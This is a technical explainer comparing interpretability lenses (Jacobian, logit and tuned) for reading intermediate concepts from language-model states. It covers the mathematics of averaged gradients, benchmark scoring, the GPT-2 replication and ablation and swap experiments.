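They also derived the error when *h* isn't Gaussian. Let *r*(*h*) be the difference between the gradient of the log density at *h* and what that gradient would be for a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance. Then

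regression matrix − average Jacobian = average of (*f*(*h*) − mean of *f*) *r*(*h*)ᵀ.

If *f* is linear, its derivative is the same everywhere and the gap is zero for any distribution. The two matrices therefore differ only if the function is curved and the states are non-Gaussian. Curvature also causes a second error, because no single matrix can reproduce a curved function. Yan and colleagues found that both errors shrink in Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, as the source layer approaches the output. They offer this as an explanation for the lens's poor readouts in early layers. Their formula for the total error adds the squared size of the gap to the squared curvature error, which is correct only if the entries of the state are uncorrelated and have variance 1. In general, the gap matters more in directions where the states vary more.

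A larger problem is that the final state isn't a function of *h* alone. Write it as *F*(*h*, *z*), where *z* stands for the states at all the other positions. Let *m*(*h*) be the average of *F* over texts in which the current state is *h*. When *h* changes, *m* changes partly because *F* responds to *h* and partly because different values of *z* tend to accompany the new *h*. Applying the same derivation to *m* gives

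regression matrix = average of ∂*F*/∂*h* + average effect of *z* changing along with *h* + non-Gaussian gap.

Only the first term on the right belongs to the Jacobian lens. In the wine example the three terms are 0, 0.8 and 0.

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) uses the lemma for a different interpretability method and spells out the missing condition, which is that whatever the state leaves out must average zero given the state. It calls the gap between the regression slope and the average derivative the Stein residual. The wine example violates the condition because the omitted *y* averages 0.8*x*. Defining *f* as *m* always satisfies the condition, but the derivative of *m* is 0.8, while a backward pass through the model returns 0.

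Gurnee and colleagues had already noted both problems, the non-Gaussian states and the dependence on other positions. The normalization adds a smaller complication. *REVEAL* (2026) points out that the effect of the normalization depends on the context, so averaging the derivatives of the final state is not the same as averaging the derivatives of the logits. If the final state is twice as large in one text as in another, the same small change to it moves the logits roughly half as much.

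### Does a small nudge avoid further inference?

Neel Nanda, who reviewed the Anthropic study at the company's request, has a more intuitive explanation for the difference. When a state represents basketball, a regression finds whatever the model tends to represent by the final layer, including associations that the later layers compute. A derivative measures the effect of representing basketball very slightly more. Nanda thinks a change this small doesn't alter what the nonlinear parts of the network do, so it triggers no further inference and the lens shows only what the state already contains.

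Stein's lemma shows that the size of the nudge can't be the whole explanation. Suppose a later circuit adds 1 to the score for "NBA" when the amount of "basketball" exceeds 1, and 0 otherwise. If the step is smoothed slightly so that it has a derivative, the derivative is 0 almost everywhere and very large near the threshold. When the amount of "basketball" is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, the average derivative and the regression slope are both 0.24. The steep part exactly makes up for the flat parts, so the averaged gradient includes as much of the inference as the regression does. The toy spider layer is a simpler counterexample. Below saturation, any increase in "spider", however small, raises the logit of "8" by six times as much.

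Nanda's argument is stronger if the states aren't Gaussian. If the amount of "basketball" is near 0 in half of the texts and near 3 in the other half, it is never near the threshold, so the average derivative is about 0 while the regression slope is 1/3. Real states may be closer to this example than to a Gaussian, since many interpretability researchers assume that a state combines a few active concepts out of a very large number. But this strengthens the argument only if the amounts of those concepts stay away from the thresholds of the circuits that use them.

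There is also a better reason to expect a regression to read out the answer before the model has computed it. Suppose that 2 texts out of 100 involve spiders, and that *s*, the amount of "spider" in the state, is 0.9 in both. Only one of the 100 texts asks about legs, and it is one of those two. The later layer adds 6 × *s* to the logit of "8" only when the text asks about legs, and the residual stream carries "spider" to the output in every text.

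| | Regression | Average derivative |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of "spider" on "8", per unit | 3 | 0.06 |
| Score for "8" at *s* = 0.9 | 2.7 | 0.054 |
| Score for "spider" at *s* = 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The regression slope is 3 because this layer adds 2.7 to "8" on average in texts about spiders and nothing in other texts. The average derivative is only 0.06 because one text in 100 contains a question about legs. The regression therefore ranks the answer, "8", above the intermediate concept, "spider", while the averaged derivative ranks "spider" first.

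The derivative in this example is 6 on the one text that contains a question about legs, so it is no less sensitive to inference than the regression. The two methods differ because the Jacobian lens gives every text equal weight, including the 98 without spiders, while the regression slope depends mostly on the texts in which "spider" appears, and those tend to contain questions about legs. So Nanda's conclusion can be right even though the small size of the nudge doesn't fully explain it.

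Gurnee and colleagues came close to testing how much the distinction matters in practice with their template lens, which covers about 12,700 common words. For each word, Claude wrote short passages that the word would naturally continue. The researchers averaged the model's states at the ends of these passages, subtracted the average for all the other words, and multiplied the difference by the inverse covariance matrix. This is approximately the regression side of Stein's lemma, with *f* as the probability that the word comes next.

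On multi-step questions whose intermediate concept was a single token, the template lens performed about as well as the Jacobian lens. It was slightly worse at showing the concept and modestly better at changing the answer when used to swap one concept for another. On a different set of questions, these small differences were reversed. But in early layers the template lens sometimes showed the answer instead of the intermediate concept, as one would expect of a regression. Directions found from correlations can evidently work well for interventions, even where their readouts are less useful.

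### Which directions survive averaging

Ostrow and colleagues object to explaining the Jacobian lens with the Gaussian form of Stein's lemma, because transformer states are far from Gaussian. A few entries of a state can be orders of magnitude larger than the rest. They started instead from Lyapunov theory, the part of dynamical systems theory that studies how small disturbances grow or shrink. In a transformer, a disturbance to one state grows or shrinks as it passes through the layers, and attention spreads it to later positions.

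The lens weights each direction in the residual stream by the product of three quantities. *Magnitude* is the average size of the response when we nudge the state in that direction. *Lag coherence* is the share of that response that remains after averaging over later positions within a text. *Context coherence* is the share of that remainder that is left after also averaging over texts.

The numbers in the following made-up example are the responses at two later positions in each of two texts.

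| Direction | Text 1 | Text 2 | Magnitude | Lag coherence | Context coherence | Lens weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Alternating | 4, −4 | 4, −4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Context-dependent | 4, 4 | −2, −2 | 3 | 1 | 1/3 | 1 |

The lens gives the largest weight to the steady direction, even though that direction has the smallest effect on the output at any one position. It gives no weight to the alternating direction, which has the strongest effect in both texts. A readout may therefore omit a concept that a prompt uses briefly, or one that has opposite effects in different prompts, even when the answer depends on it.

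A direction's weight doesn't depend on how much the states vary along it. Ostrow and colleagues prove that the directions with the most weight can account for almost none of the variance in the states or almost all of it. This fits Gurnee and colleagues' finding that combinations of a few lens directions never explained more than 10% of the variance. The direction for a word such as "spider" is a mixture of the heavily weighted directions, each contributing in proportion to how strongly its effect on the final state promotes that word.

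The product formula follows from the definitions, so it holds for any set of Jacobians, whether or not they come from a language model. It does not guarantee that each factor will be larger for the directions the lens ranks higher, or that this pattern will hold on new kinds of text. Ostrow and colleagues tested this on four open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. They fitted the lenses on Wikipedia articles, took the 50 directions with the most weight at a middle layer, and measured their responses on news, dialogues, poems, contracts and recipes. All three quantities fell steadily from the top direction to the fiftieth. The same quantities were far less ordered for directions from three standard methods, which look for high variance, slow change or predictability over time. But the high-variance directions also had large magnitudes, which on the largest model matched those of the lens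 directions after the first five.

They also trained small transformers on a task where they could control these quantities. Three hidden variables generated the text, each moving around its own ring of states. Most details of the process were random, and tokens only sometimes revealed where the variables were, so the model had to keep track of them between those tokens. The Bayes filter is known to be optimal for this task, and from it they could calculate the order in which a Jacobian lens should rank the variables.

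In one experiment, the variables differed only in their probability of continuing on course at each step (0.8, 0.9 or 0.95) instead of jumping to a random state. A token stays informative about a more persistent variable for longer, so the theory predicts a larger magnitude for that variable. The lens ranked the variables in the predicted order in every trained transformer. In another experiment, the variables moved zero, two or four places per step around a ring of eight states. A variable that moves four places moves to the opposite side of the ring at each step, so the effects of a token about it alternate and mostly cancel. The lens again gave the predicted order, with one exception in one of the two layers.

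The predictions for context coherence were less accurate. Here, an extra signal in the text determined whether a token showed a variable's true state or the opposite one. For a variable whose tokens were equally likely to show either state, the predicted context coherence was 0, but in the trained transformers it was much higher. Ostrow and colleagues suggest that transformers may tend to convert such information into a form that doesn't depend on the context. If large models do the same, averaging would lose less information than expected, though a two-layer model is limited evidence for that.

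Some pairs of positions also contribute much more to the average than others. Yan and colleagues measured the size of the Jacobian for every pair on Qwen3-8B and found that a small minority accounted for most of the total. Many of these pairs linked a position to itself or a close neighbour. The rest involved a few positions that affected many later ones, or that many earlier ones affected. They refitted the lens using only the pairs with the largest Jacobians, and counted the combinations of layer and position where a known intermediate concept appeared in the top ten tokens. Over six kinds of task, the average count was 18.7 with all pairs, 22.1 with the top 20% and 16.5 with the top 1%. But large Jacobians aren't always informative. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some source positions have gradients noisy enough to corrupt the average.

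### Gradient descent as an explanation

One might object that any network trained by gradient descent should have meaningful gradients. The backward pass in training computes the same general kind of derivatives as the lens uses, and each update shifts what a component writes toward directions that make the correct tokens more likely. Over many texts, components that represent spiders should come to write roughly along the direction that makes the model output "spider". Nanda similarly suggests that many circuits need to share a direction for a concept, and that the one that leads to the corresponding word is a natural choice for training to settle on.

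This is a plausible account of why the lens works, and it makes readable word lists less surprising. That is a reason to be cautious about treating the lists as evidence of some special organization inside the model. But the derivative still gives the causal effect of a small change, whatever the network's history.

Training by gradient descent is also neither necessary nor sufficient for a useful Jacobian lens. Ostrow and colleagues derived their Bayes filter by hand, and its Jacobian lens recovered the hidden variables in the predicted order, although the filter tracks these variables by design. GPT-2 was trained by gradient descent, but in *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens, at least at finding the model's eventual output.

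In the GPT-2 experiment, much of what the early readouts got right may have come from favouring common words. The final step that both lenses share includes a constant for each token, and these constants correlated at 0.66 with the logarithm of the token's frequency. Removing them worsened the target token's rank at the earliest layer from 43 to 910 for the logit lens and from 2,759 to 40,992 for the Jacobian lens.

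### Predicting a large change

A more serious objection is that a derivative, even averaged over texts, may not predict what happens when researchers remove or swap a whole concept. The earlier toy layer adds 6 × *s* to the logit of "8" until *s* reaches 1, and 6 after that. Suppose *s* is 0.1 in 99 texts out of 100 and 3 in the remaining one. The derivative averages 5.94. If a researcher raises *s* from 0.1 to 3, this average predicts that the logit will rise by about 17, but it rises by 5.4. The regression slope is 5.4 / 2.9, or about 1.86, so it predicts the change exactly.

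This example involves no information from other positions, and without confounding, a regression can predict the effect of a large intervention better than an averaged gradient can. Integrated gradients, which follows the path from 0.1 to 3, would also get 5.4. The Jacobian lens instead averages over states that occur in other texts, most of which may be far from that path. Yan and colleagues note that a derivative is reliable over a shorter distance when the function curves more sharply.

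The R-lens, introduced in *r lens making j lens more faithful on early layers*, replaces the local slope with a quantity that better reflects the whole activation. It does this by using the rules of relevance propagation in the backward pass.

For many uses, the direction matters more than the predicted size of the effect. An error that scales all scores equally doesn't change a readout's ranking. But if the path to "8" saturates and the path to "spider" doesn't, the averaged derivative exaggerates one relative to the other, and the ranking can change.

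Gurnee and colleagues' swaps gave uneven results with real concepts. Exchanging two countries along their lens directions produced the answer for the new country in 42 of 48 trials, but the same procedure with numbers failed in all 48. Doubling the strength of the swap often produced the intended answer where the ordinary swap had failed, which suggests that the directions were at least partly right but the change was too small. One possible reason is that a lens direction captures only part of how the model represents a concept, so swapping the amounts along two such directions leaves some of the original concept in place.

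## Testing whether a lens finds known intermediate steps

The most direct way to test a lens is to try it on prompts where the researcher already knows what the model has to work out. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares the logit lens, the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens in this way on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gurnee and colleagues built six sets of prompts in which every intermediate concept is a single token. They applied all three lenses at one chosen token position in each prompt.

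The sets are called multihop, multilingual, order of operations, poetry, association and typo. Multihop prompts, like the spider prompt, need two facts in a row. A multilingual prompt might ask in Chinese for the opposite of "small", with the English word "big" as the intermediate concept. An order-of-operations prompt contains a part that the model must calculate first. In the poetry set, the chosen position is a line break, where the model may already have picked the word to end the next line. Association prompts presumably suggest a concept without naming it, and typo prompts presumably contain a misspelled word that the model has to recognize. According to the *jacobian-lens* documentation, Anthropic wrote the prompts itself. It also released them, so others can repeat the test on open models.

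### How the scoring works

A concept counts as recovered at *k* if it appears among a lens's top *k* tokens at any layer, and pass@*k* is the share of concepts recovered. Because pass@*k* depends on the choice of *k*, Gurnee and colleagues calculated it for a range of *k* values, plotted it against log *k* and took the area under the curve (AUC). They scaled the area so that a lens that always ranks the concept first scores 1.

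This amounts to scoring each prompt separately and averaging. If *r* is the best rank that the concept reaches at any layer, and *K* is the largest cutoff, the prompt contributes

1 − log *r* / log *K*,

or 0 if *r* is larger than *K*. With a largest cutoff of 1,000, four prompts might contribute:

| Best rank at any layer | Contribution |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.33 |
| 3,000 | 0 |

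The AUC here is 0.5. Every tenfold improvement in rank counts equally. Moving a concept from rank 900 to rank 90 raises its contribution from 0.02 to 0.35, although someone who reads only the top ten tokens would miss it at either rank.

### One prompt, three lenses

In one of Gurnee and colleagues' multihop prompts, the answer is "red" and the intermediate step is Mars. The readouts are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. After that, the Jacobian lens's top token is "color", then "Mars" and finally "red", which is the order one would expect if the model first represents the type of answer required.

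The logit lens gives fragments such as "vah" and "valea" below layer 58. From layer 58 on, it shows "Mars" and "red" over the same layers as the Jacobian lens. It therefore misses "color" but finds the intermediate concept, "Mars". A test that accepts a concept from any layer would give both lenses full credit for "Mars".

The tuned lens shows "red" from layer 38 onward, with "Mars" at lower ranks in some of its readouts. This follows from its training, which optimizes it to match the model's final prediction at every layer. Once the state contains enough information to determine what kind of token the answer will be, the lens can best match that prediction by outputting the most likely token of that kind. Gurnee and colleagues think it does this. If they are right, "red" at layer 38 may only be the most likely colour, and would not show that the model had already computed the answer. A prompt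 whose answer is a less common colour would help to test this.

The other examples follow the same pattern. While the model silently evaluates 3² − 2, both the logit lens and the Jacobian lens show "nine" and then "seven", but only the Jacobian lens shows "arithmetic" and "math" in earlier layers. The difference is largest on two unusual inputs, the amino-acid sequence of a fluorescent protein and a face drawn in text characters. For both, the Jacobian lens shows a coherent series of concepts, while the logit lens shows mostly noise. The tuned lens predicts the next letter of the protein and, for the face, blank space. Gurnee and colleagues chose these prompts to illustrate how the lenses fail, so the examples don't show how often they fail.

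### Results on the six sets

The Jacobian lens had the highest AUC on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on multihop and association, and substantial on multilingual, order of operations, poetry and typo. The tuned lens came last. It recovered almost nothing on association and poetry, where the token after the chosen position is a full stop or a line break, so predicting the next token does not reveal the intermediate step.

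A small independent test gave similar results. *The Jacobian lens*, a chapter of an online course, fits a lens to Qwen3.5-0.8B, an open model with 0.8 billion parameters, using 100 texts from Wikipedia. It then runs Anthropic's six sets, but does not include a tuned lens.

| Prompt set | Jacobian lens AUC | Logit lens AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Typo | 0.781 | 0.432 |
| Order of operations | 0.638 | 0.242 |
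| Multihop | 0.530 | 0.262 |
| Multilingual | 0.484 | 0.265 |
| Association | 0.053 | 0.003 |
| Poetry | 0.039 | 0.031 |

The last two rows provide little evidence for either lens, because a model this small may not plan its rhymes at all. The other four margins are large, including the one on multihop, where the lead on Claude was modest. But the Jacobian lens's advantage depends heavily on the layer. It ranked 60% of the concepts higher than the logit lens did at layer 17 of 24, its best layer relative to the logit lens, but only 16% in the early layers.

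It is less clear that the gradient itself causes the gain. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda attributes most of the measured gain to the gradients of *later* positions' outputs, because the version restricted to the current position is only mildly better than the logit lens.

The Jacobian lens differs from the logit and tuned lenses in two ways, and the three-way comparison does not separate them. It uses derivatives, and it takes later outputs into account, while the other two are aimed at the next token. The comparison did not include a tuned lens trained to predict later tokens, which would help to separate these differences.

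Still, the gradient may contribute more than the restricted version's small gain suggests. Nanda reports that Gurnee and colleagues, judging by eye, find even this version better than the logit lens in the earlier layers. The score would largely fail to reflect this advantage, because an intermediate concept often remains in the state until later layers, where the logit lens can find it too. A lens that first shows "Mars" at layer 45 scores no higher than one that first shows it at layer 65.

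### Testing the order of the steps

Calculations with several steps allow a stricter test, because the concepts should appear in a known order. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which is solved by computing 21, then 42, then 49. All three numbers ranked low through the first third of the model, then rose together. The number 21 ranked first around layer 71, 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the final layers.

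A general tendency to rank numbers highly on arithmetic prompts would not explain this order. The joint rise is harder to interpret. The lens may at first detect only that the prompt involves numbers of about this size, so a moderately good rank is weaker evidence than first place.

Another experiment included a control for false positives. The model had to copy an unrelated sentence, "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall", while concentrating on something else, such as citrus fruits or the value of 3² − 2. In the middle of "crookedly", the Jacobian lens's top token was "orange" in the first case, and "nine" and later "seven" in the second. Without any such instruction, the target concept almost never ranked first, so the lens does not seem to produce these words on its own. However, mentioning the concept in the prompt, with no instruction to think about it, was enough to bring it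 to the top on most trials. The readout is therefore much better evidence that the concept is present than that the model is following the instruction.

### Predicting the next token

Gurnee and colleagues also tested how well each lens predicts the model's own next token, and the order reversed. The tuned lens was the best predictor at every depth. The Jacobian lens was the worst through most of the network, where its KL divergence from the model's output was higher than the logit lens's. Gurnee and colleagues consider this a desirable property of the Jacobian lens.

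The spider prompt shows why the two tests can disagree. At a middle layer, a readout that ranks "spider" first recovers the intermediate concept but fails a test of next-token prediction, because the model will answer "8". A readout that ranks "8" first does the reverse. Next-token tests therefore favour the tuned lens, while the six prompt sets put it at a disadvantage by excluding every concept that is also the answer. Next-token tests are better for studying when a model settles on an answer, and known intermediate concepts are better for studying how it got there.

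A lens that returned random words would also get a poor next-token score, though, so a poor score is not evidence that a lens is good. Better readouts of concepts also don't seem to require worse predictions. Yan and colleagues tried to separate the two abilities in the Jacobian lens by either removing the Jacobians that link a position to itself or keeping only those. The abilities tended to strengthen or weaken together.

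The logit lens may be adequate for detecting answers. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used it to test whether models settle on an answer before their written reasoning reaches it, checking at the end of each reasoning step whether the lens gave the correct answer a probability above 0.3. The paper compared the results with those of Patchscopes, which inserts an internal state into a second prompt and has the model put its content into words. The two methods agreed on 75.6% of steps at middle depth and 74.7% at the final layer. In nearly all the disagreements, only Patchscopes detected the answer. The logit lens alone detected it on 0.0% of steps at middle depth and 1.5% at the final layer.

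Li and colleagues reasonably conclude that the logit lens is conservative, but Patchscopes isn't a perfect reference. It runs further layers on the state, and those layers could compute an answer that the state did not yet contain. At the final layer, the logit lens gives exactly the model's next-token probabilities, so a disagreement there may only mean that the state contains the answer but the model is about to output something else.

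Li and colleagues also compared the logit lens with a tuned lens, and the two agreed on at least 99.2% of steps. This is compatible with the results on Claude, where the lenses differed a lot, because Li and colleagues tested only whether the answer was present. A tuned lens tends to crowd out intermediate concepts, but that doesn't affect this test.

### Where the lenses agree

Gurnee and colleagues also compared the three lenses with one another on ordinary text, a comparison that doesn't require known answers. At each layer, they measured how similar the lenses' directions were for the same tokens and how often their top tokens matched.

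In the first third of the model, no two lenses agreed on their readouts, although the directions of the logit lens and the tuned lens had a cosine similarity of about 0.9. These two lenses disagreed because the tuned lens adds a constant vector to every state. When the researchers removed this vector, the two readouts became almost identical. At these depths, the tuned lens therefore predicts better because of a correction that is the same for every text, and it extracts no more from the state than the logit lens does.

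From about layer 38 to layer 58, the Jacobian lens's directions quickly became more similar to those of the logit lens, going from nearly orthogonal to a similarity of about 0.7, but the two lenses' top tokens still rarely matched. In these layers, the Jacobian lens most often shows concepts that the logit lens misses. From layer 62 to layer 92, these two lenses' readouts converged, while the tuned lens still showed the eventual output. In the last few layers, all three showed the next token.

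The choice between the logit lens and the Jacobian lens therefore matters most in the model's middle layers. Neither lens is readable in earlier layers, and both show much the same words in later ones. The comparison also shows that similar directions can produce different readouts.

### The GPT-2 replication

The GPT-2 replication, posted on LessWrong, has the most negative results for the Jacobian lens. It covered GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) and GPT-2 Medium (355 million). The first test used 60 prompts that were not used in the fit, and measured how highly each lens ranked the model's most likely next token.

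On GPT-2 Small, the logit lens did better than the Jacobian lens at all 11 layers. Its typical rank for the correct token stayed between 1 and 43, while the Jacobian lens's was in the thousands in the early layers and between about 5 and 38 in the last two. On GPT-2 Medium, the logit lens did better at 22 of 23 layers by the post's count. The two were effectively tied at the remaining layer, with ranks of 221 for the Jacobian lens and 220 for the logit lens.

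The second test concerned the tokens one to five positions ahead. The Jacobian lens did worse at every distance, even though it averages over effects on later positions, which should suit it to this test. At layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, it was behind by 8 to 9 nats, which corresponds to giving the correct token a probability at least 3,000 times smaller. On GPT-2 Medium, the gap was 5.0 nats at one position ahead and about 7.2 at three to five. The gap grows with distance on GPT-2 Medium and is flat on GPT-2 Small, which the post interprets as a sign that the problem worsens with model size. But the gap is smaller on GPT-2 Medium at every distance.

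These gaps are so large that the Jacobian lens almost certainly did worse than assigning every token the same probability. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, so that uniform guess would give a loss of 10.8 nats per token. The logit lens must have a loss of at least a few nats on tokens several positions ahead, since nobody can predict text that far ahead more accurately. The Jacobian lens's loss is another 8 or 9 nats higher, which puts it above 10.8. It must therefore have assigned high probability to the wrong tokens, which suggests that something unrelated to the text dominated its readouts.

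One of the post's further checks hints at what that was. It kept only the largest 1% of the entries in the fitted matrix and set the rest to zero. The Jacobian lens then won at 7 of 11 layers by predicting common tokens whatever the prompt was. Across all 60 prompts, it produced only nine different top tokens, all of them filler such as commas and spaces. The entries that were kept traced back to two of the few coordinates in GPT-2's states that are known to take extremely large values.

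The replication fitted the lens on 30 sequences and later on 150, while Anthropic's study used 1,000. The smaller sample is probably not the main reason for the failure. Going from 30 to 150 sequences made almost no difference, and on Claude Sonnet 4.5 a lens fitted on 10 sequences beat both alternatives at recovering concepts. Skipping more positions at the start of each text helped much more, but not enough to change the outcome.

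The results show that a Jacobian lens is not better than a logit lens for every model and purpose. Its readout is meant to show which words a state makes the model likely to produce across many contexts, and on GPT-2 this was useless for predicting the next few words of a particular text.

But they don't affect the main claim about intermediate concepts, because neither test involved any. The first test measures next-token agreement, on which the Jacobian lens also came last on Claude, so this part of the "failed replication" agrees with the original study. In the course's test on Qwen3.5-0.8B, the Jacobian lens recovered far more intermediate concepts than the logit lens on four of the six sets, even though the model is only about twice the size of GPT-2 Medium and the lens was fitted on 100 texts. Qwen is a much newer model, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that the choice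 of test explains more of the conflict than the size of the model or the number of texts used to fit the lens.

### How scores can mislead

A lens can get good ranks by favouring common tokens, and the nine filler tokens on GPT-2 are an extreme case of this. Tests on next-token prediction are especially vulnerable because many next tokens are common. The six prompt sets are less vulnerable because concepts such as "Mars" are rarer. But a lens may still favour certain content words on every prompt, so it is worth checking whether "Mars" ranks just as high on unrelated prompts.

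Accepting a concept from any layer also makes the test easier. Suppose a lens ranked a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens at random, independently at each of 25 layers. The correct concept would appear in the top 10 at some layer on 0.25% of prompts, and in the top 1,000 on 22% of them. With cutoffs from 1 to 1,000, the lens would have an AUC of about 0.03 by chance. Scores such as the 0.039 and 0.031 on poetry are too close to that chance level to support a comparison.

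A more practical difficulty is that the test counts only hits. A concept recovered at *k* = 10 is one of up to 250 words listed across 25 layers. The researcher who wrote the prompt knows which word to look for, but someone investigating an unfamiliar prompt does not, and pass@10 does not measure how many of the other words would mislead them.

The choice of cutoff can reverse the order of two lenses. For example, one lens might rank the concept first on 40% of prompts and nowhere near the top on the rest, while another always ranks it eighth. At *k* = 1, the first lens scores 40% and the second scores 0%. At *k* = 10, the first still scores 40%, but the second scores 100%. The AUC avoids having to choose a cutoff, but as a single number it doesn't show this reversal. With a largest cutoff of 1,000, it would be 0.40 for the first lens and 0.70 for the second.

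Rank is also only one way to measure whether a concept is present. Gurnee and colleagues sometimes use another, in which they rebuild the state as closely as possible from a small number of lens directions, each with a positive coefficient. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) compared a concept's rank with its coefficient and found a correlation of just 0.24. The coefficient was exactly zero in 90.9% of the states. This is probably partly because many lens directions are similar. "Spider" and "spiders" can both rank near the top, but the reconstruction may need only one. Anyone who claims that a concept is "in" a state should therefore say which measure they used.

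Some quantities cannot be compared between layers. *Gathered, Not Admitted* points out that for any model, another model computes the same function with states that are, say, twice as large at one layer and half as large at another. The Jacobians shrink or grow to compensate. Yan and colleagues found that Jacobians are larger in early layers, which may partly reflect such differences in scale. Ranks are not affected, because the final normalization cancels any common factor.

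All six prompt sets use single-token concepts, which makes the Jacobian lens in particular look better than it is. In a separate test, Gurnee and colleagues used 126 multihop prompts whose intermediate concepts were one to four tokens long. The share of concepts that appeared in the Jacobian lens's top ten dropped sharply as the concepts got longer, and averaging the scores of a word's tokens did not help. For "photosynthesis", its closest result was the fragment "phot". The template lens, which assigns a direction to each whole word, did about equally well at every length. A high score on single-token concepts therefore does not guarantee that a lens will find the many names, phrases and technical terms that take several tokens to write.

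## Testing whether the model uses what a lens shows

To test whether the model uses "spider" to reach "8", researchers change the state along the lens's "spider" direction, let the remaining layers run and see what happens to the answer. They can also use these experiments to compare lenses, since each lens assigns "spider" a different direction.

### Ablating, steering and swapping

Let *h* be a state and *d* a lens direction scaled to length 1. Steering adds an amount α of the direction:

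*h* + α*d*.

Ablation is the special case α = −*h*·*d*, which removes the direction from the state. Without the scaling, the same α would push the state by different amounts for different lenses. *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) also scales the push to the state, so that α = 0.2 means a push one fifth as long as the state.

A coordinate swap exchanges one concept for another. The version in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* takes the direction *v*ₛ of the source word and the direction *v*ₜ of the target word, finds how much of each the state contains, and exchanges the two amounts. Let *V* be the matrix with the two directions as its columns. The amounts are *c* = *V*†*h*, where *V*† is the pseudoinverse of *V*. It gives the two coefficients for which the combination of *v*ₛ and *v*ₜ comes closest to *h*. The new state is

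*h* + *V*(σ(*c*) − *c*),

where σ exchanges the two entries of *c*.

Suppose the direction for "spider" is (1, 0, 0), the direction for "ant" is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the state is (2.3, 0.4, 1). Only "ant" contributes to the second entry, so the amount of "ant" is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. This accounts for 0.3 of the first entry, which leaves 2 for "spider". Exchanging the amounts 2 and 0.5 gives

0.5 × (1, 0, 0) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + (0, 0, 1) = (1.7, 1.6, 1).

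The third entry stays at 1 because neither direction involves it. The state's dot products with the two directions change from 2.3 and 1.7 to 1.7 and 2.3, so the words also swap places in the readout.

Ablation is less selective, because removing one word also removes much of any word with a similar direction. For example, ablating "spider" from the original state leaves (0, 0.4, 1), whose dot product with the "ant" direction is only 0.32.

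Gurnee and colleagues sometimes double the strength of a swap. In the example, this makes the "spider" coordinate negative (−1) and raises the "ant" coordinate to 3.5. *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) uses a one-sided formula. It removes the state's whole dot product with the old word's direction and adds a multiple of it, usually two or four times, along the new word's direction. Success rates from the two formulas are not directly comparable.

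### Comparing the lenses by intervention

Gurnee and colleagues ablated each lens's direction for the intermediate concept and measured the KL divergence between the model's outputs before and after. On multihop prompts, ablating the Jacobian-lens directions changed the output about twice as much as ablating the logit-lens or tuned-lens directions. They also swapped the intermediate concept for another one and counted how often the model's top output became the answer that the new concept implies. Swaps along Jacobian-lens directions succeeded substantially more often on all three sizes of Claude model.

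Part of the ablation result follows from how the Jacobian lens is defined. It defines a word's direction by its average effect on the output, so its directions give more weight to the parts of the residual stream that later layers amplify. Suppose a state has four entries, and the later layers multiply the first by 10 and leave the others unchanged. A word whose unembedding row is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) has the same vector as its logit-lens direction. Its Jacobian-lens direction, scaled to length 1, is about (0.99, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10). Removing one unit of the logit-lens direction moves the final state by 5.1, while removing one unit of the Jacobian-lens direction moves it by 9.9, about twice as far, whether or not the model needs the word to reach its answer. Ablating the Jacobian-lens directions of unrelated words would show how much of the difference measured in the real model comes from this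 amplification.

A successful swap is stronger evidence. Swapping "spider" for "ant" uses only the directions that promote those two words. If the model then outputs "6", its later layers have presumably computed how many legs an ant has. A direction that merely had a large effect on the output would be more likely to damage the answer or make the model output "ant".

Zahedi and colleagues ran similar swaps on Gemma-3-4B, an open model with 34 layers, and added controls. In one swap, they replaced "France" with "Japan" at the country's token in a prompt that asks for the capital, and checked whether the model answered "Tokyo". To estimate the most that one edit could achieve, they copied in the whole state from a prompt that named Japan. The swap results are for the Jacobian lens's best layer.

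| Edit at the entity's token | Capital of a country | Company that makes a product |
|---|---|---|
| Swap along Jacobian-lens directions | 73% | 45% |
| Swap along logit-lens directions | 2% | 16% |
| Random edit of the same size | 0% | 1% |
| Copy of the whole state | 99% | 95% |

Choosing the Jacobian lens's best layer favours it, but on capitals the logit-lens swap reached only 6% even at its own best layer.

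The order reversed when Zahedi and colleagues tried to control the next word by steering the state at the last token toward an arbitrary answer. The logit-lens direction put that answer first on at least 90% of prompts from layers 6 to 8 onward, while the Jacobian-lens direction reached that rate only from layers 22 to 30 onward. The residual stream carries the logit-lens direction almost unchanged to the unembedding, which turns it into the word. The Jacobian-lens direction represents what later layers usually turn into the word, often at a later position, so it works better as an input to further computation. The gradient's causal advantage is therefore specific to concepts that later layers still have to act on.

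Both lenses failed on antonyms and English–French translation, where neither kind of swap succeeded more than 7% of the time. Copying the whole state still worked in 80% to 88% of cases, so the state contained the necessary information. The Jacobian lens ranked these words poorly even at their own tokens, especially words with many dictionary senses. Zahedi and colleagues attribute this to the averaging, which keeps only the effects a word has consistently across contexts. A failed swap may therefore mean that the lens has the wrong direction for a concept the model uses.

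### Swapping an intermediate step

Gurnee and colleagues tested the Jacobian lens on 50 two-hop questions whose intermediate concept they knew. They swapped each concept for a random one from the same category at every token position. The answer implied by the new concept became the model's top output in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

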